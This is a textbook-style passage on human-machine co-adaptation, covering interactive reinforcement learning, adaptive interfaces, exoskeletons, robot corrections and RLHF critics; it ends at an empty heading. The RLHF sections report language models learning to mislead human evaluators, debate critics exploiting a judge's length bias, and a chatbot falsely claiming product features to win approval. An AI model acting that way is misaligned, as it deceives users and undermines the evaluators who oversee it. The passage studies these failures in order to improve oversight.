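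## Agents and devices trained while the person is also learning

The clinic could train its routing rule on old records because the person reading the scans never saw the model's output. Someone teaching a robot by praising and scolding it watches everything it does and expects more of it as it improves. Someone learning to walk in a powered exoskeleton also changes, because the same device becomes more useful with practice. Researchers use the term *co-adaptation* when the person and the machine change in reaction to each other, which makes it hard to tell which of them caused an improvement.

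The simplest version is interactive reinforcement learning with a human trainer. The agent's action is the message, and the trainer's feedback on it is the response. The main question in designing the algorithm is how to interpret the trainer's numerical feedback.

### Praise as a forecast and praise as a comparison

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, proposed a method called TAMER. The agent learns a model $\hat H(s,a)$ that predicts the trainer's feedback for taking action $a$ in situation $s$, and then takes the action with the highest prediction. If the model is a weighted sum of features $\psi(s,a)$ with weights $w$, each piece of feedback $h$ changes it by

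$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,\big(h - \hat H(s,a)\big)\,\psi(s,a), \qquad a = \arg\max_{a'} \hat H(s,a')$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. TAMER never adds up future rewards. Knox and Stone argue that an attentive trainer has already considered an action's long-term effects, so the agent only has to work out which recent action the feedback was about.

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, interpret the same number differently. Their method, COACH, treats it as a judgement of how the action compares with what the agent usually does:

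$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, h\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ is the probability that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. The formula is the score-function estimator with the trainer's feedback in place of the reward. The ideal feedback is the *advantage*, $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$, where $Q$ is the expected total reward after the action and $V$ is the average of $Q$ over the agent's current choices. A trainer who gives this feedback has already subtracted $V$ as a baseline.

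Suppose three actions are worth 4, 7 and 10. The middle action deserves feedback of about $+3$ when the agent nearly always takes the worst one, but about $-3$ once it nearly always takes the best one. The best action deserves less praise as the agent takes it more often, because $V$ approaches 10.

### When the trainer stops praising

Suppose a trainer has taught a delivery robot to wait at the kerb. The robot predicts feedback of 4 for waiting and 0.8 for driving on, because driving on has earned some praise elsewhere. Each new piece of feedback moves a prediction halfway towards the new value. The trainer thinks the robot has learned to wait, so they either say nothing or give faint praise, worth 0.5.

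| Times the robot has waited since | Prediction if silence counts as 0 | Prediction after faint praise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.38 |
| 3 | 0.50 (drives on next time) | 0.94 |
| 4 | – | 0.72 (drives on next time) |

If silence counts as a reward of zero, the robot unlearns the habit after three silences. TAMER avoids this because Knox and Stone skip the update when the feedback is zero, reasoning that the trainer may have stopped paying attention. But TAMER does update on faint praise, so the fourth "good" makes the robot go into the road.

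COACH multiplies each update by the person's feedback, so silence, which counts as zero, changes nothing, and faint praise makes waiting slightly more likely. Subtracting a running average of past feedback, a sensible baseline for ordinary rewards, would do harm here because silence would fall below the average and the robot would learn to wait less.

MacGlashan and colleagues produced this failure on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot. They used TAMER to train it to stay put when it saw a ball, giving many quick rewards, and then to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed put, but after they rewarded it once for staying, it drove forward.

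With COACH, the robot learned five behaviours in under two minutes each. The trainer was one of the researchers and knew how to exploit the method, so this is more a demonstration than a test. For one behaviour, the trainer taught the robot to follow the ball, used the ball to lead it to the cylinder, and then gave a large reward of $+4$. The robot makes a decision every 33 milliseconds, so it isn't obvious which decisions that reward should reinforce. COACH multiplies the credit by a factor $\lambda$ for each step further back. The researchers used $\lambda = 0.95$ for ordinary feedback, which halves the credit in under half a second. For the $+4$ they used $\lambda = 0.9999$, which takes almost four minutes to halve it, so the reward reinforced the whole approach. TAMER credited only decisions from the last 0.2 to 0.8 seconds and couldn't learn this behaviour.

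COACH stands for "Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans", but Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* that it can behave sub-optimally when trainers give rewards, comment on whether an action fits the target behaviour, or even give advantages. They proved that an episodic variant converges for all three kinds of feedback.

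### Do people really grade on a curve?

MacGlashan and colleagues tested their assumption on Mechanical Turk workers, who trained a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without stepping on certain squares. After every step, the workers moved a slider between $-50$ (a mild electric shock) and $+50$ (praise and treats). The dog's behaviour was fixed in advance. In the first two rounds it was bad, alright or good, depending on the group. In the third round every dog took the same safe but roundabout path.

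| Behaviour in the first two rounds | Average feedback for the first step of round three |
|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 |
| Alright | −18.3 |
| Good | −10.8 |

People who had seen the dog perform badly praised it for the same step that the others scolded it for. A model that predicts feedback from the situation and the action alone, as TAMER's does, can't represent this difference.

The results fit the advantage less well. If feedback followed the advantage, a dog that was alright before and still is should earn about zero for its step, and the formerly good dog should get the harshest feedback. The alright dog had the lower average instead, though the difference wasn't significant. People evidently judge relative to past behaviour, but they also seem to dislike the roundabout path itself. Real feedback probably fits a mixture of the two interpretations.

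### Ten minutes each from fifty trainers

Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *GUIDE*, tested real-time feedback on a larger group. Fifty people with no experience of the tasks or algorithms each trained agents by moving a mouse pointer up and down a scale while they watched. The three tasks were bowling, finding treasure in a maze, and catching an opponent in the maze. The method adds the feedback to the task's own reward at each step,

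$$r_t = r_t^{\text{task}} + h_t$$

after shifting it back by one or two seconds to allow for the trainer's reaction time. Meanwhile, a second network learns to predict the feedback. After ten minutes the person leaves, and this network supplies the feedback for another ten.

In the two maze tasks, GUIDE achieved up to a 30% higher success rate than the same reinforcement learning algorithm without human feedback, and reached the same level in half the time. It also beat a modernised version of TAMER by up to 40 percentage points, averaged over all 50 trainers. The comparison with TAMER is harder to interpret because TAMER learned only from the person, while GUIDE also received the task's reward. In bowling, all the methods did about equally well.

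People who scored higher on tests of spatial reasoning and reflexes tended to train better agents. (The paper gives the correlation as 7.522, which is impossible, so only its direction is useful.) The choice of trainers can therefore affect a comparison between two training methods, especially in small studies where the researchers are the trainers.

GUIDE treats feedback as a reward, so the problem of rising standards returns. A trainer might give $+0.6$ for a way of searching the maze early on and $-0.2$ for the same behavior later. The network that replaces the trainer will then predict a value in between, such as $+0.2$, and keep rewarding a habit the trainer had begun to discourage. Adding feedback to the reward can also change the goal. The treasure hunter loses one point per step, so a trainer who gives $+1$ for every promising step removes most of the incentive to hurry.

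*Pref-GUIDE* (2025), a follow-up, learns from preferences between stretches of behaviour instead of from the raw numbers. This should help when the trainer's standards rise over time, provided the stretches are close together, because the trainer will have judged both by roughly the same standard.

### Typing with a backspace key

An *adaptive interface* turns a person's signal into an action and learns from what the person does next. Gao, Reddy and colleagues (2022) built one, *X2T*, for people who can't use a keyboard. The user looks at one of eight words on a screen, the interface guesses which one from a webcam image, and the user presses backspace if the guess is wrong. Cursor's systems also learn from users' reactions, but X2T adapts to a single user and updates after every word.

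X2T starts from an ordinary gaze tracker, which gives each word $u$ a probability $\bar\pi(u\mid x)$. A second network learns to predict the chance that the user will keep the word, and the interface multiplies the two:

$$\pi(u\mid x)\;\propto\; p_\theta(\text{kept}\mid x,u)\;\bar\pi(u\mid x)$$

The tracker might give "house" 50% and "horse" 30%, while the network predicts that the user would keep "house" 20% of the time and "horse" 90% of the time. The products are 0.10 for "house" and 0.27 for "horse", so the interface types "horse". After each word, the network takes one training step towards predicting what the user did.

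Twelve people each made 250 selections with the plain tracker to provide starting data, then 250 with X2T and 250 more with the tracker. Half used X2T first for these later selections, so general practice and fatigue affected both systems equally. X2T was more accurate for 10 of the 12 people. It mostly held its initial accuracy while the tracker's declined, probably because people shifted in their seats and the light changed. The backspaces were reliable feedback because users corrected mistakes and left correct words alone 98.6% of the time.

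Gao and colleagues then asked whether the users had adapted too. They replayed the recorded webcam images through the other interface and found that X2T did better on images recorded with X2T than on images recorded with the plain tracker. It also did better than the plain tracker on the images recorded with X2T. They conclude that users had adapted specifically to X2T, but these two comparisons aren't enough. Here are some invented figures that fit both:

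| Interface | Images recorded with the plain tracker | Images recorded with X2T |
|---|---|---|
| Plain tracker | 70% | 75% |
| X2T | 80% | 85% |

In this table, people looked at the words more clearly during the X2T phase, which improved both interfaces by five points. Adaptation specific to X2T would improve X2T more than the tracker, so testing for it requires all four numbers.

The same issue affects a pilot study of X2T in one person with a brain implant. X2T chose the intended one of four buttons 60.7% of the time, compared with 46.3% for a fixed interface. But the researchers tested the fixed interface by replaying brain signals the person produced while using X2T, so any adaptation to X2T would have put the fixed interface at a disadvantage. The fixed interface had also learned from older recordings.

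### An interface that never learns the goal

Backspaces still tell the interface when it is wrong. Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2022), in *First Contact*, train an interface without labels, ratings or any knowledge of what the user wants. They assume that people give more consistent commands when an interface is intuitive, and they measure this with *mutual information*, the amount that one quantity reveals about another:

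$$I\big(x;(s,s')\big) = H(x) - H(x\mid s,s')$$

Here $x$ is the user's command, $s$ and $s'$ are the situations before and after it, and $H$ is uncertainty in bits. If a user gives four commands equally often, $H(x)$ is 2 bits. If the command can always be identified from the change on the screen, no uncertainty remains and the score is 2. If a confused user gives either of two commands equally often for the same change, 1 bit remains and the score is 1. If the user gives up and always sends the same command, the score is 0.

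Twelve people used a mouse to steer a cursor to targets through an interface that rotated the mouse's direction by an unknown angle. The program tried an angle for ten attempts, computed a score, and chose the next angle, for a total of up to 300 attempts. In under 30 minutes, the interface became much better than one with random rotations. The score correlated strongly with how close the cursor stayed to the target (rank correlation 0.87), although the program had no access to the target's location.

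For most users, the angle ended up near 0 or 180 degrees. An upside-down mouse (180 degrees) can score well because people can learn to reverse their movements, and the score depends on consistency rather than the cursor's direction. The interface therefore learned part of the mapping, and the user learned the rest.

The study doesn't show how much each contributed. Reddy and colleagues varied whether people used the learning interface or the random ones first, which balances the effects of general practice. However, each random rotation lasted only ten attempts, while the learning interface's successive angles became similar as it settled, so users got much longer practice with nearly the same mouse. A fairer control would keep one random rotation for as long. Participants attributed the difference mostly to the machine. They rated "the system improved over time" at 5.83 out of 7 with the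 learning interface and 3.33 with the random ones, while their ratings of their own improvement didn't differ significantly (6.08 and 5.58).

The score can also favor worse interfaces. In older data from a game about landing a spacecraft, an assistant overrode many of the player's commands to prevent crashes. When the score measured effects one step ahead, the commands seemed to do little, and the better interfaces scored lower. When it measured effects at the end of the game, the better interfaces scored higher, because a player who hasn't crashed can still choose where to land. So someone has to know in advance how far ahead users are trying to control things.

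### Dividing the credit for an exoskeleton

*How adaptation, training, and customization contribute to benefits from exoskeleton assistance* (Poggensee and Collins, 2021) measured co-adaptation much more directly. The exoskeleton pushes at the ankles during each step, and four numbers control the size and timing of the push. A program tunes those numbers to the wearer. It tries each setting for two minutes, estimates the wearer's energy use from their breathing, and moves towards the settings that require the least energy.

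Fifteen beginners walked with the device on a first test day and then, in most cases, on five training days. One group of five got settings that the program kept improving from day to day. These are the energy savings compared with wearing the device switched off:

| Wearer and settings | Energy saved | Added at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner, standard settings | 10.0% | 10.0 points |
| Practised, standard settings | 30.6% | 20.6 points |
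| Practised, customised settings | 39.3% | 8.7 points |

So about half of the final saving came from practice, and roughly a quarter each from the device's immediate help and from customisation. (The saving compared with ordinary shoes would be smaller, since the device adds weight.)

The arithmetic is right, but the division is approximate because the first figure is the average of all fifteen people, while the other two come from the five in this group. Customisation also depends on practice. The program gradually settled on stronger pushes, which beginners often can't tolerate, so the 8.7 points are what customisation adds for a practised wearer, and nobody measured what it would add for a beginner.

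A before-and-after comparison would have credited the tuning program with the whole rise from 10.0% to 39.3%. Let $J(\theta,k)$ be the saving with settings $\theta$ and a wearer of skill $k$. Then

$$J(\theta_1,k_1) - J(\theta_0,k_0) = \underbrace{J(\theta_1,k_1) - J(\theta_0,k_1)}_{\text{better settings}} + \underbrace{J(\theta_0,k_1) - J(\theta_0,k_0)}_{\text{better wearer}}$$

Measuring the left side alone doesn't separate the two terms. Retesting the old settings on the practised wearer gives the missing value, $J(\theta_0,k_1)$, which is the 30.6% in the table.

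The wearer may still have learned something from the changing settings that they would not have learned from steady ones. Poggensee and Collins controlled for this with a group that practised with a device whose settings never changed. Its members didn't know the settings were fixed, and their saving reached 28.2%. On this comparison, the tuning program accounts for about 11 of the 29 points, with a standard error of about 4 points because each group had only five people. The fixed group also included some people who did well from the start, which may have made the program look less useful than it was.

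Varied settings seemed to speed up learning. Wearers in the tuned group got close to their best with the standard settings after 131 minutes, compared with 218 minutes in the fixed group. But too much variation did harm. In a third group, the program started from scratch each day, and the saving with standard settings reached only 17.5%.

How long people need to practice varies between devices. *Metabolic cost adaptations during training with a soft exosuit* (2019) reports that a hip-assisting suit reduced wearers' metabolic energy use by 6.2% at first and by 10.5% by the third 20-minute session, after which the reduction levelled off. Five months later it was still 10.1%. Since wearers keep the skill this long, researchers can't retest the same people as beginners after a break.

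### Robots that people correct by hand

Recent work on robots relies heavily on corrections. The robot runs a *vision-language-action model*, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements, and a person takes over when the robot is about to fail. *Hand-in-the-Loop* (2026) describes a system for robots with fingers that lets the operator either take full control or add small adjustments while the model keeps working. The resulting data is on-policy, meaning that the corrections start from situations the current model's own actions led to.

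The recordings mix the work of two agents, which complicates credit assignment. Suppose a robot starts to lose its grip at step 180, the operator takes over at step 200, and the task succeeds. If every step of a successful attempt counts as good, training reinforces the 20 steps that made the rescue necessary. *OopsieRecover* (2026) therefore separates the steps just before the takeover, which are evidence of the failure, from the operator's steps, which show a better way to continue.

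The operator's steps aren't always good either. According to *ROVE* (2026), takeovers of humanoid robots often include moments when the person's hands and the robot's are misaligned and the person is still getting used to the controls. A model that imitates the whole takeover will copy the fumbling too. *ROVE* treats corrections as data of mixed quality and learns to estimate which parts help. *OHP-RL* (2026) also allows for imperfect corrections, using them as a reference for updating the model rather than as demonstrations to copy.

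*BEE* (2026) keeps the large model frozen and trains a smaller policy on top of it. Another model predicts how a person would correct each proposed movement and how consistent those corrections would be. If operators always shift the gripper to the left but disagree about its height, the policy has to follow the leftward correction but can try different heights. *BEE* succeeded 91.2% of the time on average, compared with 57.5% and 42.1% for two other methods with the same amount of data, and it needed the fewest human interventions on all three real-world tasks.

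Some teams also train a model to replace the person who corrects the robot. Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene*, trained a model to detect when a robot's attempts are not making progress and return the robot to a promising position. People intervened 57% less than with the best earlier methods, and the average success rate was 8.6% higher. Comparing methods is more reliable than tracking interventions over one training run, because operators also intervene less when they are tired or have learned to trust the robot.

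### Holding one side still

Changing the machine more slowly gives the person time to adapt before the program evaluates the change. Suppose one exoskeleton setting cuts the wearer's energy use by 20% at once and 25% after practice, while another cuts it by 12% at once and 35% after practice. A program that uses two-minute trials would pick the first, because such short trials leave out the setting's effect on the wearer's habits, which the score-function estimator also leaves out. With longer trials it would pick the second, but these could take too long to be practical. Poggensee and Collins's program tried 180 settings in 360 minutes of walking over five days. The average wearer in their study needed 109 minutes of practice to get close to their best, and at that rate 180 settings would take 327 hours. Skill carries over between settings, so the actual time would be shorter, but still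 far longer than a volunteer would walk.

Using fresh participants, as Hilgard and colleagues did in their loan study, keeps earlier practice out of the data, but it requires more recruitment and produces a machine tuned for beginners. Poggensee and Collins took their standard settings from a pilot in which ten people walked for only two days. The strongest push in those settings was 0.54 newton-metres per kilogram of body weight. In the practised group, the program had reached 0.68 and was still increasing the push when the study ended. Fresh participants therefore suit a device that people will use once, such as a ticket machine, much better than one they will wear every day.

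Freezing the machine makes the person's learning visible, and freezing part of it, as *BEE* does, gives the operator a more stable system to work with. But a frozen model can't adapt as the person changes, as the gaze tracker's decline showed. A less time-consuming compromise is to let the machine learn and regularly bring back an old version for comparison. The exoskeleton program did this for two of every 18 minutes of training to measure the wearer's progress. Using a separate group with fixed settings took far more time, since five people spent about 29 hours each in the laboratory, or roughly 145 hours in total, and none of them got a customised device.

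## Critics and reward models on either side of a human judge

The exoskeleton's program could measure its success from the wearer's breath, but no instrument can measure whether an explanation or a piece of advice is good. Developers of language models therefore pay people to judge answers and then train on the verdicts, a method known as *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). Each judgment can involve up to three models: one writes the answer, another may critique it, and a third learns to predict the verdict. When judges start to approve more answers, it is hard to tell which model caused the change, or whether anything has improved.

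### Three models and their losses

The judge's message has two parts, an answer $m$ and, if there is a critic, a critique $c$:

$$x \;\rightarrow\; m \sim p_\theta(m\mid x) \;\rightarrow\; c \sim q_\psi(c\mid x,m) \;\rightarrow\; r \sim H(r\mid x,m,c) \;\rightarrow\; R_\phi(x,m)$$

The downstream module is the *reward model* $R_\phi$, which gives each answer a score. It usually learns from pairs of answers. If the judge preferred $m_1$ to $m_2$, the loss is

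$$-\log \sigma\big(R_\phi(x,m_1) - R_\phi(x,m_2)\big)$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the gap between the scores into a predicted probability that the judge prefers $m_1$. If $m_1$ scores one point higher, that probability is 73% and the loss is 0.31. If it scores one point lower, the loss is 1.31.

The answering model then trains on these scores instead of on the judge. It maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[R_\phi(x,m) - \beta \log\frac{p_\theta(m\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(m\mid x)}\right]$$

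where $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this stage and $\beta$ sets the penalty for drifting away from it. As with Shu and colleagues' hints, the penalty keeps the model close to answers that the reward model can score reliably. Suppose two answers are equally likely at first, and the reward model mistakenly gives the worse one an extra point. With $\beta = 1$, the fully trained model picks the worse answer 73% of the time. With $\beta = 0.2$, it does so 99% of the time.

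Backpropagation works inside each of the three models but not between them. Gradients can't pass through the human judge from the verdict back to the answer and the critique. They also can't pass from the reward model's score back to the answering model, because an answer consists of separate words, which can't be changed by small amounts. Developers therefore train the answering model with a score-function method, often PPO, which keeps each training step small.

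The reward model is thus a learned model of the user that supplies scores instead of gradients. It also reproduces the judges' mistakes, because a reward model that predicts all their verdicts has a very low loss even if a third of those verdicts are wrong.

### Why approval can rise

Suppose the answering model is right on 60% of questions, and judges approve 75% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. Overall approval is $0.6 \times 0.75 + 0.4 \times 0.30 = 57\%$. Three different changes would each raise it to 66%.

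| What changed | Answers that are right | Right answers approved | Wrong answers approved | Overall approval | Verdicts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 75% | 30% | 57% | 73% |
| Better answers | 80% | 75% | 30% | 66% | 74% |
| More persuasive wrong answers | 60% | 75% | 52.5% | 66% | 64% |
| A critic that confirms right answers | 60% | 90% | 30% | 66% | 82% |
| A critic that exposes wrong answers | 60% | 75% | 15% | 51% | 79% |

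A developer who sees only the approval column can't distinguish the three middle rows. The last row is worse, because a critic that works correctly makes approval fall. To work out what happened, someone has to know which answers are right for at least a sample of questions.

### Approval without correctness

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had such a sample in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small models on two tasks. In the first, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program to solve a coding puzzle.

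For the stories, the researchers tried a general reward model trained on public chat preferences and a task-specific one trained on people's judgements of such arguments. For the programs, a pilot study found that people mostly checked code with two or three simple tests, so the training reward was whether a program passed the two easiest tests in the dataset. The researchers then had people judge answers from before and after training on 250 questions per task. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes per story question, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes per program. Both groups earned more for correct judgements and didn't know which model had produced an answer.

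| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong judgements | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Stories, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed, so this result belongs in the persuasion row of the earlier table. (The last column uses only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.) The evaluators hadn't become lazier, since they used the full three minutes on the stories either way and spent slightly longer on the programs after training, 558 seconds against 540. The trained model's wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote, while the earlier model's wrong programs typically failed the first test. When Wen and colleagues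 trained on true correctness instead, the answers improved and the wrong ones misled people far less often.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll's *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts) reports serious faults in the story experiments, found by examining the code. The reward models never received the story, so they could judge only how plausible an argument sounded. The answering model received a story cut so short that about 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. It therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and it was not rewarded for correctness.

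They repeated the training with the general reward model, full stories, a newer base model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward no longer increased at the expense of correctness. With the newer model but the stories still cut off, accuracy barely rose. They didn't repeat the human study, the task-specific training or the programming training. In the programming task, about a third of the problem descriptions had also been cut off, and a tight length limit may have encouraged dense, unreadable code.

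The original evaluators did approve more wrong answers, so the study still shows that a model trained only on a stand-in for people can fool them. But it is poor evidence of how often ordinary RLHF has this effect. Its faults are still instructive because the error began in the downstream module, the reward model. A reward model without the facts can reward only persuasiveness, so the answering model learns to persuade.

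### Paying the critic to win

A critic could help the judge notice such answers, but it needs its own training target. One option is to reward it for persuading the judge to reject the answer. This is the idea behind *debate*, in which two models argue in front of a judge who knows less than they do.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model this way on mathematics problems. The same network wrote the solutions and the critiques, and a weaker, frozen language model served as the judge. The judge voted eight times on each solution. The solution's reward was the share $r$ of votes that accepted it, and the critique's reward was $1-r$.

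This target rewards honest and misleading critiques equally if they lower the judge's approval by the same amount. An honest critique that cuts approval of a wrong answer from 50% to 20% raises the critic's reward by 0.3. A misleading critique that cuts approval of a right answer from 90% to 60% raises it just as much, and the answering model loses reward for a correct solution.

In early experiments, the critiques kept getting longer and won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards long texts. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably produces this kind of exploitation by default. They limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words, and the judge's verdicts then stayed reliable for much longer than without a critic. The solutions reached a peak accuracy of 74.7%, compared with 72.6% when the judge saw only the solution and 77.3% when training used the known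 answers. Accuracy also stayed near its peak, whereas without a critic it declined as training went on. This stability is more useful than the higher peak, because a developer who lacks the right answers wouldn't know when to stop training.

Another option is to reward the critic when the judge's verdict is correct. In the example above, the misleading critique would then lose 0.3 instead of gaining it. This requires questions with known answers, and the critic's reward still depends on the judge reacting to the critique. Kenton and colleagues found that training a critic to convince the judge of the correct verdict worked but was slow, perhaps because the judge was too noisy and too hard to sway. The repair service had the same difficulty when its two displays worked almost equally well.

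Even this target can reward a bad critique. If an answer is wrong, a made-up flaw that persuades the judge to reject it gets the same reward as the real one. The critic also has to know more than the judge. According to Kenton and colleagues, Elasky and colleagues found in 2026 that untrained debaters help only when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. A critic with that ability can work more as a verifier than as an advocate, as it does in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026).

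Some critics advise a model that will revise its answer, so they can be rewarded based on the revision. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) compares three ways to reward a critic. The first scores the critique by itself, for qualities such as being specific and faithful. The second scores only whether the revised answer is better, so a useless critique gets credit for anything the model would have fixed anyway. The third uses the original answer, the critique and the revision to judge whether the critique identified a real weakness and the revision fixed it.

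### Paying the critic to find planted bugs

OpenAI tried a target that depends much less on persuasion. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that comments on code. Most of its training data came from this procedure:

1. A contractor takes code written by ChatGPT, inserts a subtle bug and writes down what the bug is.
2. The contractor checks that an existing critic misses the bug in at least one of three attempts.
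3. The contractor ranks several critiques of the altered code, knowing where the bug is.
4. A reward model learns to predict the rankings, and the critic trains on the reward model.

A critique can't convince a judge who inserted a bug that the bug isn't there. Contractors also agreed more often on how to rank critiques when they had a known bug to check against. Critics trained without planted bugs did much worse in automated tests, and McAleese and colleagues suspect the noisier rankings were the cause.

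Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons on naturally occurring bugs and in more than 80% on planted bugs. The human critics had a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per critique. CriticGPT invented more bugs than the human critics did. Contractors who edited its comments wrote more complete critiques than contractors working alone, and included fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT did by itself.

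The team also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that one contractor had rated flawless, most of which wasn't code. When the critic reported a problem, a second person who saw the critique lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. Without critiques, second raters gave similarly low ratings to 6% of the answers rated flawless. The gap probably overstates the benefit of reading a critique, because the 24% covers only answers the critic had already flagged. Some second raters may also have believed problems the critic had invented.

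The case for giving the critic a separate objective is strong, because a reward for finding a known bug doesn't increase when the critic becomes more persuasive without becoming more accurate. But CriticGPT's reward was the contractor's overall ranking, which also reflected style and any other problems the critique mentioned. The contractor had to check those other problems without a reference, so the critic still had some incentive to sound convincing.

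The objection to using planted bugs is that they differ from the bugs models produce. The planted ones were more severe and harder to find. Suppose 80% of planted bugs are security holes and 20% are unhandled inputs, while natural bugs are 30% security holes and 70% unhandled inputs. If one critic finds 90% of security holes and 40% of unhandled inputs, and another finds 70% of each, the first does better on planted bugs (80% against 70%) but worse on natural ones (55% against 70%).

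| | Planted bugs found | Natural bugs found |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised critic | 80% | 55% |
| Even-handed critic | 70% | 70% |

Training on planted bugs would favour a critic that specialises in them. Something similar happened with CriticGPT, which learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs. McAleese and colleagues suggest training models to plant the bugs instead, which should make the bugs more like natural ones.

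The target is also only a proxy for a better answering model. CriticGPT's team assumed that judges who catch more bugs produce better training data, which leads to a better answering model, but training answering models with and without the critic was too expensive. In a more direct test, contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a hard programming problem was correct, and an early critic didn't significantly help them. Both critics and the models whose mistakes they have to find are much stronger today.

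### What helps a human judge

The judge in Kenton and colleagues' experiment was a language model, and people may react differently. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people across five experiments. Participants chose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technical subject, read an argument about it, and chose again. About half started with a mistaken general belief about the subject.

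Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, but fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after an exchange with a single model that argued for one statement, whether or not it was right. The debate group had more to gain because it started below the 50% expected from guessing, and its final score was still not high. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found a similar pattern for claims about COVID-19, where accuracy rose 6.9% after debates and fell 1.3% after advice from one model.

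A persuasive adviser can mislead a judge when no opponent argues the other side. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which judges agreed more often with stronger advisers and became less accurate as a result.

With language models as judges, Carro and colleagues got mixed results. In one setting, debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of Claude Sonnet 4 from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the drop could be due to chance. A critic that trains with a simulated judge could therefore learn arguments that affect people differently. No debater in these human studies was trained to win, so the studies don't show whether people could resist a critic that was.

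The form of the help also matters. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked people to check sentences written by Google's Gemini, with help from a model that searches the web. When people saw the model's verdict, confidence and explanation, they relied on it too much. When they saw only its search results and selected quotations, the help benefited them where the model was right and didn't hurt them where it was wrong.

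The researchers combined this with a routing rule that sent people only the sentences the model was unsure about. On those 280 sentences, unassisted people were right 71.3% of the time and the model 60.5%. Over all 1,918 sentences, the model alone was right 87.7% of the time. Sending the uncertain sentences to unassisted people raised accuracy to 89.3%, and also showing those people the evidence raised it to 91.3%. But as people gained practice, the evidence stopped helping and the more directive kinds of help became harmful. A critic that suits new judges may therefore need replacing after a few weeks.

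### Asking for the verdict later

Critics give the judge more information about the answer. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduces *reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation*, in which the judge instead sees the answer's consequences before rating it.

Suppose a customer wants a television with 8K resolution and the shop has none. If the chatbot falsely claims that one model has it, the customer may be 90% sure that the claim is true and buy that model. If a suitable purchase counts as $+1$, an unsuitable one as $-1$ and no purchase as 0, an immediate rating reflects the customer's expected value of $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$, while a hindsight rating reflects the actual value of $-1$. If the chatbot is honest, the customer buys nothing and both ratings are 0. The false claim therefore scores higher than the honest answer on immediate ratings but lower on hindsight ratings.

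In general, let $b(s\mid m)$ be the customer's belief about the state of the world $s$ after reading message $m$, let $P(s)$ be the actual probability, and let $U(s,d)$ be the value of decision $d$. The two kinds of rating then measure

$$V_{\text{now}} = \sum_s b(s\mid m)\,U(s,d) \qquad\text{and}\qquad V_{\text{later}} = \sum_s P(s)\,U(s,d)$$

The chatbot can raise the first by changing the customer's belief. It can raise the second only by helping the customer decide well.

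Waiting for real consequences would be slow and sometimes harmful, so Liang and colleagues had a language model play the customer, simulate the outcome and compare two conversations. This has the usual risks of simulated users, but the simulated outcome doesn't have to be perfect as long as the chatbot's claims can't influence it. In one experiment, training on immediate ratings gave customers an average value of $-0.71$. Training on hindsight ratings gave them $+0.18$, and still gave $+0.12$ when the small chatbot's own model ran the simulation.

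They then tested two trained chatbots on 200 people, who shopped for products with hidden features. People rated the chatbot, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and rated it again.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value to the customer | −0.16 | 0.43 |
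| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings are nearly identical, so approval at the end of the conversation would not have revealed which chatbot was misleading people. Short-term approval may have hidden a similar problem when OpenAI released its flattering version of GPT-4o.

Hindsight is easy to provide in the shop because the computer stores a record of every product's features, and a purchase either meets the requirement or doesn't. Career advice has no such record, and its effects take years to appear. People in this study who bought nothing received no further information, so the second rating wouldn't reflect it if a chatbot wrongly talked someone out of a good purchase.

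### Scoring the reasons as well as the verdict

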